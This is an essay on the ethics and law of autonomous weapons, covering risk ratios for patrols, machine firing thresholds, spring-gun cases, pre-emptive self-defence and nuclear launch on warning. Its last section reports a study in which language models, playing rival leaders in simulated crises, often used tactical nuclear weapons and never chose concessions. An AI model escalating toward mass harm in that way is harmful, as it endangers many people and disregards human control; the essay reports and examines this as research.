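Under their rule, if the soldiers on patrol would give a second warning on a road near their own homes, they owe the stranger one too. This test is useful, but it does not establish how careful an army must be, so an army that was equally careless with everybody would satisfy it.

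### Luban's exchange rate

Luban proposes a "risk transfer ratio", which is the extra risk a tactic places on civilians divided by the risk it removes from soldiers. If the ratio is above one, soldiers are avoiding a smaller risk by imposing a larger one, which he thinks treats their lives as worth more than civilians' lives. When he put a similar question to officers at the US military academy, one major who had fought in Iraq replied that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable". Luban admits that these officers, who all taught ethics, were not a representative sample.

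Luban works through the cellar example with invented numbers. If there are Germans in the cellar, giving a warning exposes Richards to a 50% chance of death or injury. If only one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, his overall risk from giving a warning is 5%. Without a warning, any civilians in the cellar are certain to be killed or hurt, so Luban puts the ratio of their risk to Richards's at 20 to 1.

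This calculation uses the base rate for the soldier's risk but not for the civilians'. Since nine cellars in ten contain civilians, their average risk is 90%, and the ratio is 18 to 1. The correction makes little difference here, but it can reverse the answer. If nine cellars in ten contained Germans, Luban's method would give about 2.2 to 1, which apparently means Richards may not throw the grenade without a warning. Applying the base rate to both risks would give about 0.2 to 1. The corrected version is better when nobody knows whether the target is a threat.

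The corrected ratio for the patrol is 80 to 10, or 8 to 1, so the patrol should wait. The ratio depends on how many people are in danger. With four people in each harmless car, it would be 32 to 1. With one person in each car but eight soldiers killed by each successful bomb, it would be 1 to 1.

Luban adds that the ratio alone can't settle the matter, because some risks are too large to demand of anyone. He thinks a 50% chance of death or injury was probably too much to ask of Richards, but 5% may not have been. The patrol's 10% chance of losing a soldier is nearer the lower figure, but patrols meet more than one car. A patrol that waited for ten such cars would have about a 65% chance of losing at least one soldier. An army that asks soldiers to wait must therefore also make waiting safer, for example with barriers that stop cars farther away.

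Luban's strongest argument is that soldiers have a special duty to protect their own citizens from enemies, but everyone has a duty not to hurt innocent people through their own violence. He compares the opposite view to saying that a motorist may drive less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners. He also points out that, oddly, the citizen-in-uniform argument implies that a foreigner serving in the army would owe enemy civilians more care than a citizen serving beside him would.

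Kasher and Yadlin can reply that the bombers created the danger by using ordinary cars. That is a good reason to blame the bombers for a tragic mistake, but it doesn't explain why an innocent driver, who did not help them, should bear that danger instead of the soldiers.

Luban would prefer the officers who write the rules of engagement to decide how much risk soldiers must take. They have more time to think than a soldier under fire, and their own survival isn't at stake. The same is true of whoever sets a weapon's firing threshold in advance, so that person can't be excused in the way a frightened sentry might be.

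### Innocence, benefit and loyalty

In *The Just Distribution of Harm*, McMahan uses the term "priority of combatants" for the view that soldiers need not accept a greater risk to spare civilians. Under this view, soldiers may endanger enemy or neutral civilians to avoid a greater danger to themselves, and on some versions even to avoid a lesser one. The stronger version would let the patrol fire despite the 8-to-1 ratio.

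The soldiers may be fighting for an unjust cause, which is one reason to question this priority. McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that such soldiers do not have the same right to kill as those who resist them. If he is right, a patrol in an unjust invasion can't justify shifting any of its danger onto the driver, because it should not be on the road at all. The other arguments about the patrol mostly assume that its cause is just.

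It may also matter who benefits. If the patrol protects a town from bombers, the residents might reasonably accept some danger from it. But a policy of firing at every car that is 20% likely to be a bomb kills four innocent drivers for each bomb it stops. If all the drivers are residents, the town gains only if the average bomb would have killed more than four residents. The argument does not cover a lorry driver passing through, because he bears the danger without getting the protection.

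Kasher and Yadlin seem to draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that an operation is meant to benefit civilians. They distinguish Afghanistan from Gaza partly because American forces were supposed to be protecting Afghan civilians, which made harming those civilians harder to justify. The two views are compatible if soldiers may expose the people they protect to some risk, but only as long as those people end up safer overall.

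Seth Lazar, another philosopher, defends special duties to one's own side. As Luban reports his argument, the duty not to harm strangers cannot always outweigh a duty to protect people. Otherwise no state could fight even to stop a massacre, since some innocent people would die. A soldier's duty to his fellow citizens might then sometimes outweigh his duty not to harm foreigners.

Luban replies that soldiers can often fight more carefully, so they don't have to choose between recklessly harming strangers and abandoning their own people. This answers Lazar when the careful method is safe enough to use. It is less satisfying for the patrol, because waiting endangers the soldiers' comrades, to whom they may feel more loyal than to any civilian. Luban notes that if such loyalty were decisive, an army could reduce its duties to civilians just by training its soldiers to care more about each other.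 That is a good reason to limit the weight given to loyalty, though not to ignore it.

A simpler approach is to start from the egalitarian view that soldiers and civilians have an equal claim to safety, so anyone who favours one group has to give a reason. The patrol can't divide the deaths evenly, but if it counted each death equally, it would wait. An unjust cause or better protection may be a reason to ask soldiers to accept more risk. Luban thinks their profession is another reason, because risk is part of a soldier's honour, as it is of a firefighter's. A letter in The New York Review of Books objects that being killed is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for conscripts.

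These adjustments matter most in close cases. If the car were 60% likely to be a bomb, firing at 100 such cars would kill 40 innocent drivers, and waiting would kill 30 soldiers. People who agree about the 20% car could reasonably disagree about this one.

### An unmanned patrol

Suppose the army replaces the soldiers with an armed robot that an operator supervises from a distant base, and nobody else is close enough to be hurt. With the same odds, firing at 100 cars still kills 80 innocent drivers, but waiting now means losing 10 robots and no lives.

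Kasher and Yadlin's main argument for firing no longer applies, because there is no citizen in uniform on the road. Using a robot also removes much of their disagreement with Margalit and Walzer. In The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin said that soldiers could accept a "cost" to spare civilians without putting themselves in danger, and Margalit and Walzer doubted that this described real battles. An army with an unmanned patrol can risk equipment without endangering soldiers, so both sides have reason to make the patrol wait before firing.

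The best-known argument for sending a robot instead of a person comes from the American philosopher Bradley Strawser. According to his principle of unnecessary risk, anyone who orders another person to do something good should not expose that person to lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. Strawser concludes that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft instead of crewed ones if it can do so without losing significant capability.

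But the principle, as Olsthoorn quotes it, also requires that the safer means not violate justice or make the world worse. It supports replacing the soldiers with a robot, but not letting either fire on weaker evidence. Once the robot has taken the soldiers' place, the principle gives no further reason to shoot, because no soldier's life depends on the shot.

Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override his principle. Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He extends the principle to psychological trauma and moral guilt, which drone pilots can suffer even when they are physically safe. He thinks a state fighting a just war should use autonomous weapons if they could follow the laws of war as reliably as human-operated ones. But he also says that losing such a weapon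 has "zero direct moral cost", so an army can reasonably require more confidence before the weapon fires, which gives the unmanned patrol a reason to wait.

Taking soldiers out of danger can also help civilians. Olsthoorn notes that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and give its operators a better view. Sending a pilot instead, just to show a willingness to take risks, could endanger both the pilot and the people below. This is a problem for Walzer if he wants soldiers to accept risk as proof of good intentions. His requirement is easier to defend as a practical demand that soldiers do what is needed to spare civilians, even when it is dangerous.

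Armies may also carry out more missions when their soldiers are safer. Olsthoorn observes that armies can use drones where they would not have sent a crewed aircraft, and that these drones kill more civilians than using no force would have. Similarly, more patrols following the same firing rule would kill more innocent drivers, even with no soldier in danger. According to the German military-ethics journal Ethik und Militär, it is still unclear how remote weapons redistribute risk overall.

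### Can an army kill to save equipment?

Self-defence normally permits killing because an attacker threatens somebody's life. A robot has no life to defend, and most people would not accept that an owner may kill a thief just to keep a car.

War differs in that soldiers may kill an enemy fighter who attacks an empty tank, because he is a lawful target whatever the tank is worth. But this permission covers only fighters, and there is an 80% chance that the driver is not one. The value of the robot would have to justify a large risk of killing an innocent person. American rules may still allow the shot, because they also permit force to protect designated property, but the moral case for it is much weaker than if it protected a crew.

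A defender of the shot can reply that losing the robot, like losing an uncrewed boat that protects sailors, exposes people to danger later. Suppose the robot guards a base, and each loss creates a 5% chance that a soldier will die before a replacement arrives. Losing 10 robots would then lead to an average of 0.5 soldier deaths, while always firing would kill 80 drivers, or 160 times as many people. The deaths would be equal only if each lost robot led to eight deaths.

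Some equipment might be that important, such as the only radar that warns a city of incoming missiles. But the claim is too speculative unless the army can explain who would be in danger, how soon, and why it could not protect them in another way. Luban objects similarly to the idea that soldiers' lives count for more because they are military "assets" who may save others. If we guess at the lives a soldier might save, we also have to guess at the lives a dead civilian might have saved, perhaps as a surgeon. The same applies if we value a robot over a driver because of the lives the robot might save.

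Losing a machine could also defeat a just mission. If the robot is clearing a road for ambulances, letting a bomb destroy it might leave wounded people without help. That danger should count, just as it would if the bomb threatened the wounded directly. But the army should weigh it against the danger to the driver rather than simply cite the importance of winning the war. Luban notes that the words "concrete and direct" in the proportionality rule exclude that kind of argument. If an army could justify each shot by the value of winning the whole war, almost any number of dead drivers would seem acceptable.

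Luban rejects the argument that a democracy must keep its own casualties low or its public will stop supporting a just war, because it would let an army kill more foreign civilians if its public were more easily discouraged. An argument from scarce equipment has the same flaw. It would reward poor planning by giving an army that sent out one expensive robot with no spare more freedom to shoot than an army that had planned for losses, even though the drivers on the road were equally innocent.

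## Should a machine need more certainty than a soldier?

A robot on patrol may have less reason to fire than a soldier, but people disagree about how certain it must be before firing. Some lawyers and philosophers would hold both to the same standard and judge the machine by its results. Others would be stricter with the machine, because fear or lack of time cannot excuse its mistakes. A third group thinks only a person should decide to kill someone, however accurate the machine is.

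### Judging machines by their results

When Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, Michael Schmitt, who later helped devise the inequality for attacks under uncertainty, replied that the group was holding machines to a higher standard than weapons that people operate. Human Rights Watch had warned that enemies could fool a robot by hiding their weapons. Schmitt answered that fighters have fooled soldiers by posing as civilians for centuries, and nobody concludes that soldiers' weapons are unlawful. In his view, the law requires both people and machines to be reasonable, not perfect.

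Under Schmitt's reading, doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A machine doesn't hesitate, so people have to program the amount of doubt at which it will hold fire. Software might lower the probability that someone is a fighter if sensors detect a child, and raise it if they detect a weapon. He expects choosing the threshold to be harder than calculating the probability, since troops can accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

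Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that armies may use machines once they follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. If a machine would also harm fewer civilians, he thinks the law would require an army to use it. He wants to compare machines with real soldiers, who are tired, frightened and biased. In a 1993 experiment he cites, naval officers trained in air defence judged approaching aircraft in six scenarios. They ignored base rates and gave more weight to evidence that supported their final conclusion. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

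The experiment is good evidence that people misjudge threats, but it doesn't show that machines do better. To argue that they do, Heller relies on rapid progress in recognizing objects, such as a commercial system that identifies some weapons with nearly 95% certainty. But recognizing a rifle is much easier than predicting whether its owner will shoot. Heller accepts part of this point when he discusses a mother running after children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He thinks a machine would be at least as good at telling a toy from a real gun, but that a person would be more likely to recognize a game if the guns looked real and the mother didn't shout anything clear.

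Even if soldiers and machines have to meet the same standard, they may need different thresholds of certainty. In the earlier example of the patrol, a wrong shot kills one driver, and waiting when the car is a bomb carries a 50% chance that a soldier dies. The threshold is therefore 1/1.5, or about 67%. If a robot faces the same 50% chance of being destroyed, and each lost robot creates a 5% chance that a soldier will die later, waiting carries a 2.5% chance of a soldier's death. The threshold then rises to 1/1.025, or about 98%.

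### Arkin's robot that can wait

Ronald Arkin made this difference the basis of his case for military robots. In a 2009 book he argued that a robot, with no life to protect, could move closer to a suspect, or even let itself be destroyed, to find out whether the person was hostile. He also argued that it would feel no anger or panic. He cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

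Heller uses the same argument for fighters who might be faking surrender. He thinks a machine would almost certainly wait longer than a soldier before firing, and so gather more information. But a robot will wait only if its owners program it to, and the owners of an expensive robot might program it to defend itself. The argument also doesn't apply to a ship's gun, because waiting endangers the crew.

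Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed shot and blocks any that would break the law of war or the rules of engagement. Changing the permanent rules would need permission from two people. In a simulation, the governor stopped an aircraft from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. But it depends on other software to identify the target. It would probably have let a Patriot battery fire at the British Tornado in 2003, because the battery's software had already labelled the jet a missile.

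No armed force has publicly said that it uses the governor. Drone makers have mostly used autonomy to help weapons reach their targets despite jamming, which makes a drone more effective but no more likely to hold fire. Arkin came to support a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could meet his standard, though he opposed a permanent ban. The closest thing to his idea in current use may be the checks that Palantir reportedly added to Maven after the Minab strike, since they are meant to find reasons not to attack, but they only advise an analyst and don't block the strike.

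### Why a machine's mistakes are harder to excuse

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish between justifications and excuses. A person with a justification did something permissible, while a person with an excuse did something wrong but doesn't deserve the usual blame. Suppose a sentry has two seconds to decide whether to shoot, and kills a harmless driver. The driver did nothing to lose his right to live, so many people would say the sentry wronged him. They might still excuse the sentry, because few people could have done better in his place.

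Heller quotes the philosopher Linda Eggert, who argues that autonomous weapons don't face the kind of difficulty that might lead the law to permit a wrongful act. He takes her to mean that only a being that suffers may kill, and replies that most soldiers in a firefight just want to survive. This reply seems to support Eggert, because the wish to survive is a large part of the sentry's excuse, and a machine has no such wish.

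The people who set the machine's threshold can't use the sentry's excuse either. Heller observes that they work in the "cooler moments" before combat, and he expects them to make better decisions because they have time to consider and debate alternatives. He is probably right, but having that time also means they have to justify their decisions. A sentry who fires when he is 67% sure makes one choice under pressure, while an engineer who sets the threshold at 67% does so from the safety of an office, for every road where the army uses the machine. The engineer accepts that, among cars exactly at the threshold, the machine will kill one harmless driver for every two bombers it stops.

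The stricter standard should also cover officers who write soldiers' rules of engagement, because they too decide in safety, much as the court in *McCann* judged the planners more strictly than the soldiers. The standard should depend on whether someone decides under fire or in advance, and using a machine leaves more of the decision to people who have time to think.

A stricter standard also doesn't always require a higher threshold. When every life counted equally, the interceptor guarding a city had a threshold of only 3.8%. Raising it to 95% just because a machine is firing would leave many residents to die. The engineer should count the deaths from both kinds of error fairly, without the allowance for panic that we might give a sentry.

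### Simpson and Müller on fair risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reject the claim that nobody would be responsible for a robot's killings. They think the more important question is whether using the robot would distribute risk fairly.

Their argument begins with the idea of a tolerance level in ordinary engineering, which is how reliable a system has to be, given what it costs, what it is worth and who would suffer if it failed. A bridge, for example, might have to carry five-ton vehicles for 100 years. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses in rain that comes only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because making it strong enough would have taken resources from better uses.

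For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet the required standard. If regulators accept hallucinations in one in 1,000 users of a malaria drug, they have to study many patients to know whether it meets that standard. The same can be true of weapons. Simpson and Müller imagine a tolerance level that allows a robot to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If the designers, regulators and commanders had all done their jobs, nobody would be to blame for that death, though it would still be a tragedy.

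The obvious objection is that the tolerance level should be zero. Civilians did not agree to the risk, and the army that sends the robots is protecting its own soldiers at their expense. Simpson and Müller test this objection with a population of 20 million people, each of whom has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. They compare four policies:

| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
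|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | The risk falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | The risk falls to zero for 10 million people and to 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than Policy E but seems unfair, because it puts some people in more danger to make others safer. If robots redistribute risk this way, civilians have a strong complaint.

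Simpson and Müller reply that robots could be more like policy G. They compare the danger robots pose to civilians with the danger an all-human army would pose in the same war, not with peacetime. In their analogy, a dam is built to protect a village from floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Policy H would be fairer than G, but it isn't available because robots replace the soldiers, so the remaining risk can't be shared equally. Rejecting G would leave both civilians and soldiers in more danger.

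They conclude that robots must meet two conditions. Civilians must face less risk from a force with robots than from one without them, and that risk must be as low as technology can feasibly make it. The second condition makes their standard stricter than Heller's. A robot that kills half as many civilians as human soldiers would still fails the second condition if its makers could feasibly halve the number again.

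The first condition needs to hold for each group of civilians, not just on average. Simpson and Müller suggest, for example, using robots to attack pickup trucks armed with machine guns in areas held by Islamic State. Suppose soldiers would kill 20 of a district's 10,000 civilians, with the risk spread evenly. Robots would kill only 10, but all 10 would be among the 500 civilians who drive pickups. The average risk would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, while the drivers' risk would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. This is the same unfairness as in policy F, and an overall error rate would not show it.

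The comparison also requires an estimate of how many civilians soldiers would have killed by mistake. Without good records of such deaths, a government could claim its robots are safer and nobody could check. Simpson and Müller want governments to test and license these weapons rather than ban them. They don't claim that their two conditions are sufficient, because robots might also make it too easy to start a war.

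They also consider the objection that being hunted by a machine is uniquely horrible, so people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human. They expect this horror to fade as robots become familiar, just as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so its fading would not show that the objection was mistaken.

### Can accuracy ever be enough?

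Some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that such a machine treats its victim as a data point. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains that on this view it matters how people are killed, including how the decision is made, not only whether they are killed.

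This is known as the dignity objection, and it covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. It has much less force against a gun that shoots down missiles, because nobody is inside the target. The ICRC considers the concern most serious for weapons aimed directly at people, and thinks it might rule them out. The concern might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people.

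Heller replies that machines don't really decide to kill, because they apply rules people gave them. He adds that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows no more about its victims than someone who activates an autonomous weapon. He also argues that victims often couldn't tell which kind of weapon had hit them, and that some might prefer an accurate machine to a soldier who could show mercy but doesn't. He admits that he can't refute someone who thinks avoiding dehumanization matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths.

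Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, agrees that the dignity objection doesn't apply only to autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires a mortar doesn't know which enemy it will kill either. But he notes that the comparison could equally be a reason to condemn the older methods. One of Heller's own examples of impersonal killing is the signature strike, which was controversial even within the US government.

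Leveringhaus puts more weight on a soldier's freedom not to fire. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German so absorbed in the spring weather that he had forgotten to take cover. They scared him away instead of shooting him. A machine programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have fired. Heller points out that the British sergeant disapproved, because the German's friends would now learn where the trenches were. Heller also cites figures from Vietnam suggesting that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat, so such mercy may be rare.

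Leveringhaus thinks that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of this freedom. On this view, accuracy is an incomplete test, and a machine only as accurate as a soldier would not be good enough, because it would remove the chance of mercy without saving anyone. This seems more persuasive than an absolute ban based on dignity, which would require an army to accept more civilian deaths to keep a human making the decision.

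He is more worried about weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict. An autonomous submarine might mistake a refugee boat for a warship, and if its owners couldn't contact it after the war ended, it could go on killing, as old landmines do. He thinks using such a weapon in most populated places is reckless, even if nobody intends to harm civilians.

### What the spring-gun cases suggest

In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), an English court ruled on a simpler automatic weapon, the spring gun, which fires when somebody disturbs a wire. Holbrook had set one in 1825 in the walled garden where he grew valuable tulips, and he put up no warning because he wanted to catch a thief. A young man named Bird climbed in to recover a neighbour's escaped peahen, and the gun badly wounded him. The court held Holbrook liable. Parliament had by then banned most spring guns, with an exception for those inside a house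 at night.

Unlike Bird, Marvin Katko really was a thief. In 1967 he broke into an empty farmhouse in Iowa to take old bottles and jars, and a shotgun that the owners, the Brineys, had wired to a bedroom door shot him in the leg. In *Katko v Briney* (1971) the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award against them. The court relied on the principle that an owner may not do by a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot Katko themselves for stealing jars, so it didn't help them that he was a thief.

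This principle prevents a device from shooting when its owner could not lawfully do so, but leaves open whether it may shoot whenever its owner could. The California Supreme Court considered that question in *People v Ceballos* (1974), after a pistol wired to a garage door shot a teenage burglar in the face. The owner argued that he could lawfully have fired if he had been there. The court disagreed, and added that the trap would not have been excused even if he were right. A person who is present may realize that he doesn't need to shoot, whereas such devices are "without mercy or discretion" and can also hit children, firefighters or police officers.

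The analogy with war holds well in one respect. A commander should not gain permission to kill by using a machine, so if soldiers may not fire at an unidentified car, neither may a robot. The reasoning in *Ceballos* also supports a stricter standard for the machine if a soldier in its place might have noticed an innocent explanation. An anti-personnel mine resembles a spring gun because it can't distinguish a soldier from someone looking for a lost animal.

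But soldiers may do much more in person than householders. They can lawfully kill a sleeping enemy fighter, so the principle doesn't prevent a machine from attacking him. Householders can usually call the police, while a ship under missile attack has nobody to call. The Brineys were also protecting jars in an empty house, and the law gives people more freedom to use deadly force when an intruder threatens somebody's life.

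Modern weapons can also allow more discretion than a wire, since an operator may be able to stop them and their software can check several signs before firing. This weakens the reasoning in *Ceballos* only if the weapon holds fire when a careful person would. The spring-gun cases therefore count most heavily against a machine that guards equipment or empty land by firing at anyone who approaches, and least against a ship's gun that can reliably distinguish a missile from an airliner.

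## May software answer a predicted attack on a state or a computer network?

A state, like the owner of a spring gun, doesn't gain a right to attack by leaving the decision to a machine. Software may therefore answer a predicted attack only if the state itself may strike first. Rules separate from the law of war govern whether one state may use force against another. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

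### When a state may strike first

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this makes a state wait until the enemy attacks. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein comes close to that reading, though he would let a state intercept an attack that the enemy has irreversibly set in motion. The American lawyer Thomas Franck thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first attack that might be decisive.

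Lawyers who think a state may lawfully strike first usually rely on the *Caroline* test. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". NATO's definition of an imminent threat to individual soldiers uses similar words.

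In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys (2020) borrows three labels for force used before an attack from the lawyer Ashley Deeks. Anticipatory self-defence meets the *Caroline* test, for example when enemy bombers are on their way. Pre-emptive force stops a particular plan that a state thinks will soon become an attack, for example when an invasion force is gathering at the border. Preventive force targets a serious threat when nobody knows where or when the attack will come. The legal case is weakest for preventive force. The usual example is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the Security Council condemned.

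The best argument for a wider rule is that the last safe chance to stop an attack may come long before the attack is imminent. President George W. Bush's government argued in 2002 that an enemy could hide a nuclear or biological weapon until it was used. A state that waited until the need to defend itself was "instant," as Webster required, might act too late to save a city.

But predictions made that far ahead are often wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons that turned out not to exist. A wider rule would also apply to both sides, so if one state may attack because it expects its rival to attack, the rival has a reason to attack even earlier.

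Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, think algorithms could make decisions about answering a predicted attack more accurate or worse. Algorithms seem most likely to help with anticipatory self-defence, where there are signs of an attack to detect. Software that predicts a war months ahead would have few past wars to learn from, and a rival could change its behaviour once it knew what the software was looking for.

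### Who has to believe that an attack is coming?

The *Caroline* test doesn't specify who must find the need overwhelming. A court could ask whether an attack was really coming, whether the state believed it was, or whether that belief was reasonable. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the necessity requirement "strict and objective". Leys expects that courts dealing with autonomous weapons will move further towards asking only what was really happening. An investigator can ask a soldier what she thought she saw, but may be unable to work out why a complex program fired.

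Under that approach, even a reasonable mistake would be unlawful. But after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and several other governments seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively proposed excusing honest and reasonable mistakes when a state has to react immediately.

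If software fired by mistake, a court could still ask whether the mistake was reasonable. The people who set the threshold believed that anything above it would be an attack, and the court could examine how they tested that belief and why they used the weapon where they did. The European Court of Human Rights judged the planners in *McCann* in much the same way.

A state that claims self-defence must prove the facts that justify it, and an autonomous weapon may destroy the evidence. The Israeli Harpy drone dives into the radar it attacks. Leys notes that if it struck a school because an enemy had put a radar on the roof, the only record of the radar might be lost with the drone. He proposes an "orange box" rule, under which a weapon must save and transmit its data before it strikes first. An enemy could jam the transmission, so the rule would protect people only if the weapon also had to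 hold fire when it could not send its data.

### If a machine fires first by mistake

Leys proposes a stricter rule for swarms of drones. Suppose a swarm is patrolling a disputed border when a missile radar locks on to it, and the software calculates that a missile would destroy 5–10% of the drones. Under this rule, the swarm could dodge but could not fire until the missile had exploded, unless the attack threatened human life. Losing a few drones would harm a country less than an accidental war would. The exception weakens the rule, because the software still has to predict whether people are in danger.

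A weapon that loses contact with its commanders may also keep attacking after a war has ended. Leys would have it fire only in self-defence after a set time, such as 72 hours, unless it receives confirmation that the fighting continues. The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 faced a similar problem during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. They had been out of contact with their command for two days when American ships dropped practice depth charges nearby. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo because he did not believe the Americans were attacking.

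If a weapon fires by mistake, the victim has to decide whether it may hit back. Leys argues that the attack might not count as an "armed attack" under the Charter if no commander ordered it. He relies on a 1986 ruling that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, and on later doubts about naval mines. This argument is weak because a state that sends its own armed drone across a border does more than supply weapons to others, and because the court in the oil platforms case expressly left open whether mining a single warship could be an armed attack.

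Leys is more convincing on the practical point that a government able to blame a technical fault and offer compensation gives the other side a way to avoid retaliating without looking weak. But the victim has to believe the explanation, and a state that attacked on purpose would have good reason to give the same one.

### Who went to war?

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks what would be wrong with an automated attack if the machine made no mistake. In his example, a system monitors armed groups around the world and detects a real and imminent threat that diplomacy can't stop. It attacks before any official can respond, and harms as few civilians as possible. Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?"

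Just-war theory traditionally requires a proper authority, usually a state that represents its people, to decide whether to go to war. Phillips thinks the machine can't meet this requirement because nobody can veto its war. If a public rejects a war fought in its name, that is a sign the cause may be bad. The people a war is meant to help may also know better than their rescuers whether it is worth fighting.

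To the objection that the government authorized the war when it switched the system on, Phillips answers that supporters such as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh want machines to enforce the law impartially, not to carry out a nation's political will. These supporters hold that a war that is just in every other respect does not need a proper authority to start it. Phillips grants that a competent machine would probably not have started the Iraq War.

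His objection is convincing against a system with a general mandate to find and attack enemies, but much less so against a battery set up to shoot down missiles heading for the capital, because the government has already decided what the battery should do and when.

Phillips rejects a different objection, from the political scientist Heather Roff, who argues that defending a country with autonomous weapons would be disproportionate because they would provoke hatred and an arms race, and so make peace harder to reach. Phillips replies that any military advantage causes resentment, and that states must still try diplomacy first. He also expects the states that build these weapons to be stable democracies with "abundant oversight". That looks optimistic, because the Pentagon's responsible-AI office has been so short-staffed and because China and Russia are also building such weapons.

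### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

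Petrov later said he would have expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even.

The Petrov case is better evidence for independent checks than for human judgement alone, though people often cite it as proof that a human must stay in the loop. The outcome was partly luck, because Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's flaws, and he doubted that the other officers would have done the same. He had no power to launch anything, so his superiors might also have found the error. A computer could have reached the right answer if its designers had required radar to confirm every satellite warning. However, a person can sometimes notice that an apparent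 attack makes no sense even when no rule covers it.

### Launch on warning

Russia and the United States both keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. Once officers have detected it, checked the warning and briefed the president, he may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch.

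Supporters of launching on warning argue that it deters a first strike. Missiles in silos can't move, so an enemy might be tempted to destroy them if it thought they wouldn't be launched first. Critics reply that submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later, when the facts were clear. If the attack is real, a country with such submarines loses some of its missiles by waiting, but a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war. Even if waiting did a hundredth as much harm as a mistaken launch, the threshold formula would require about 99% certainty, far above Petrov's even odds.

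### Pledges to keep humans in control

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control in November 2024. The two exceptions are Israel, which doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, but it doesn't specify whether a computer or an officer would launch the strike.

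The pledges are political statements, and no inspector checks them. They cover the decision to use the weapons, not the software that detects an attack or advises a leader. A state would still meet its pledge if its president had ten minutes to decide and the software had issued a false warning with high confidence, because a human would still be in control.

### Language models in simulated crises

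Researchers have begun testing what such advice might look like. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

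Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that had them. Still, the result is worrying for launch on warning, where there is always a deadline. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent could see the attack but not that it was accidental. A state hit by another country's malfunctioning weapon would also see the attack without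 knowing it was an accident.

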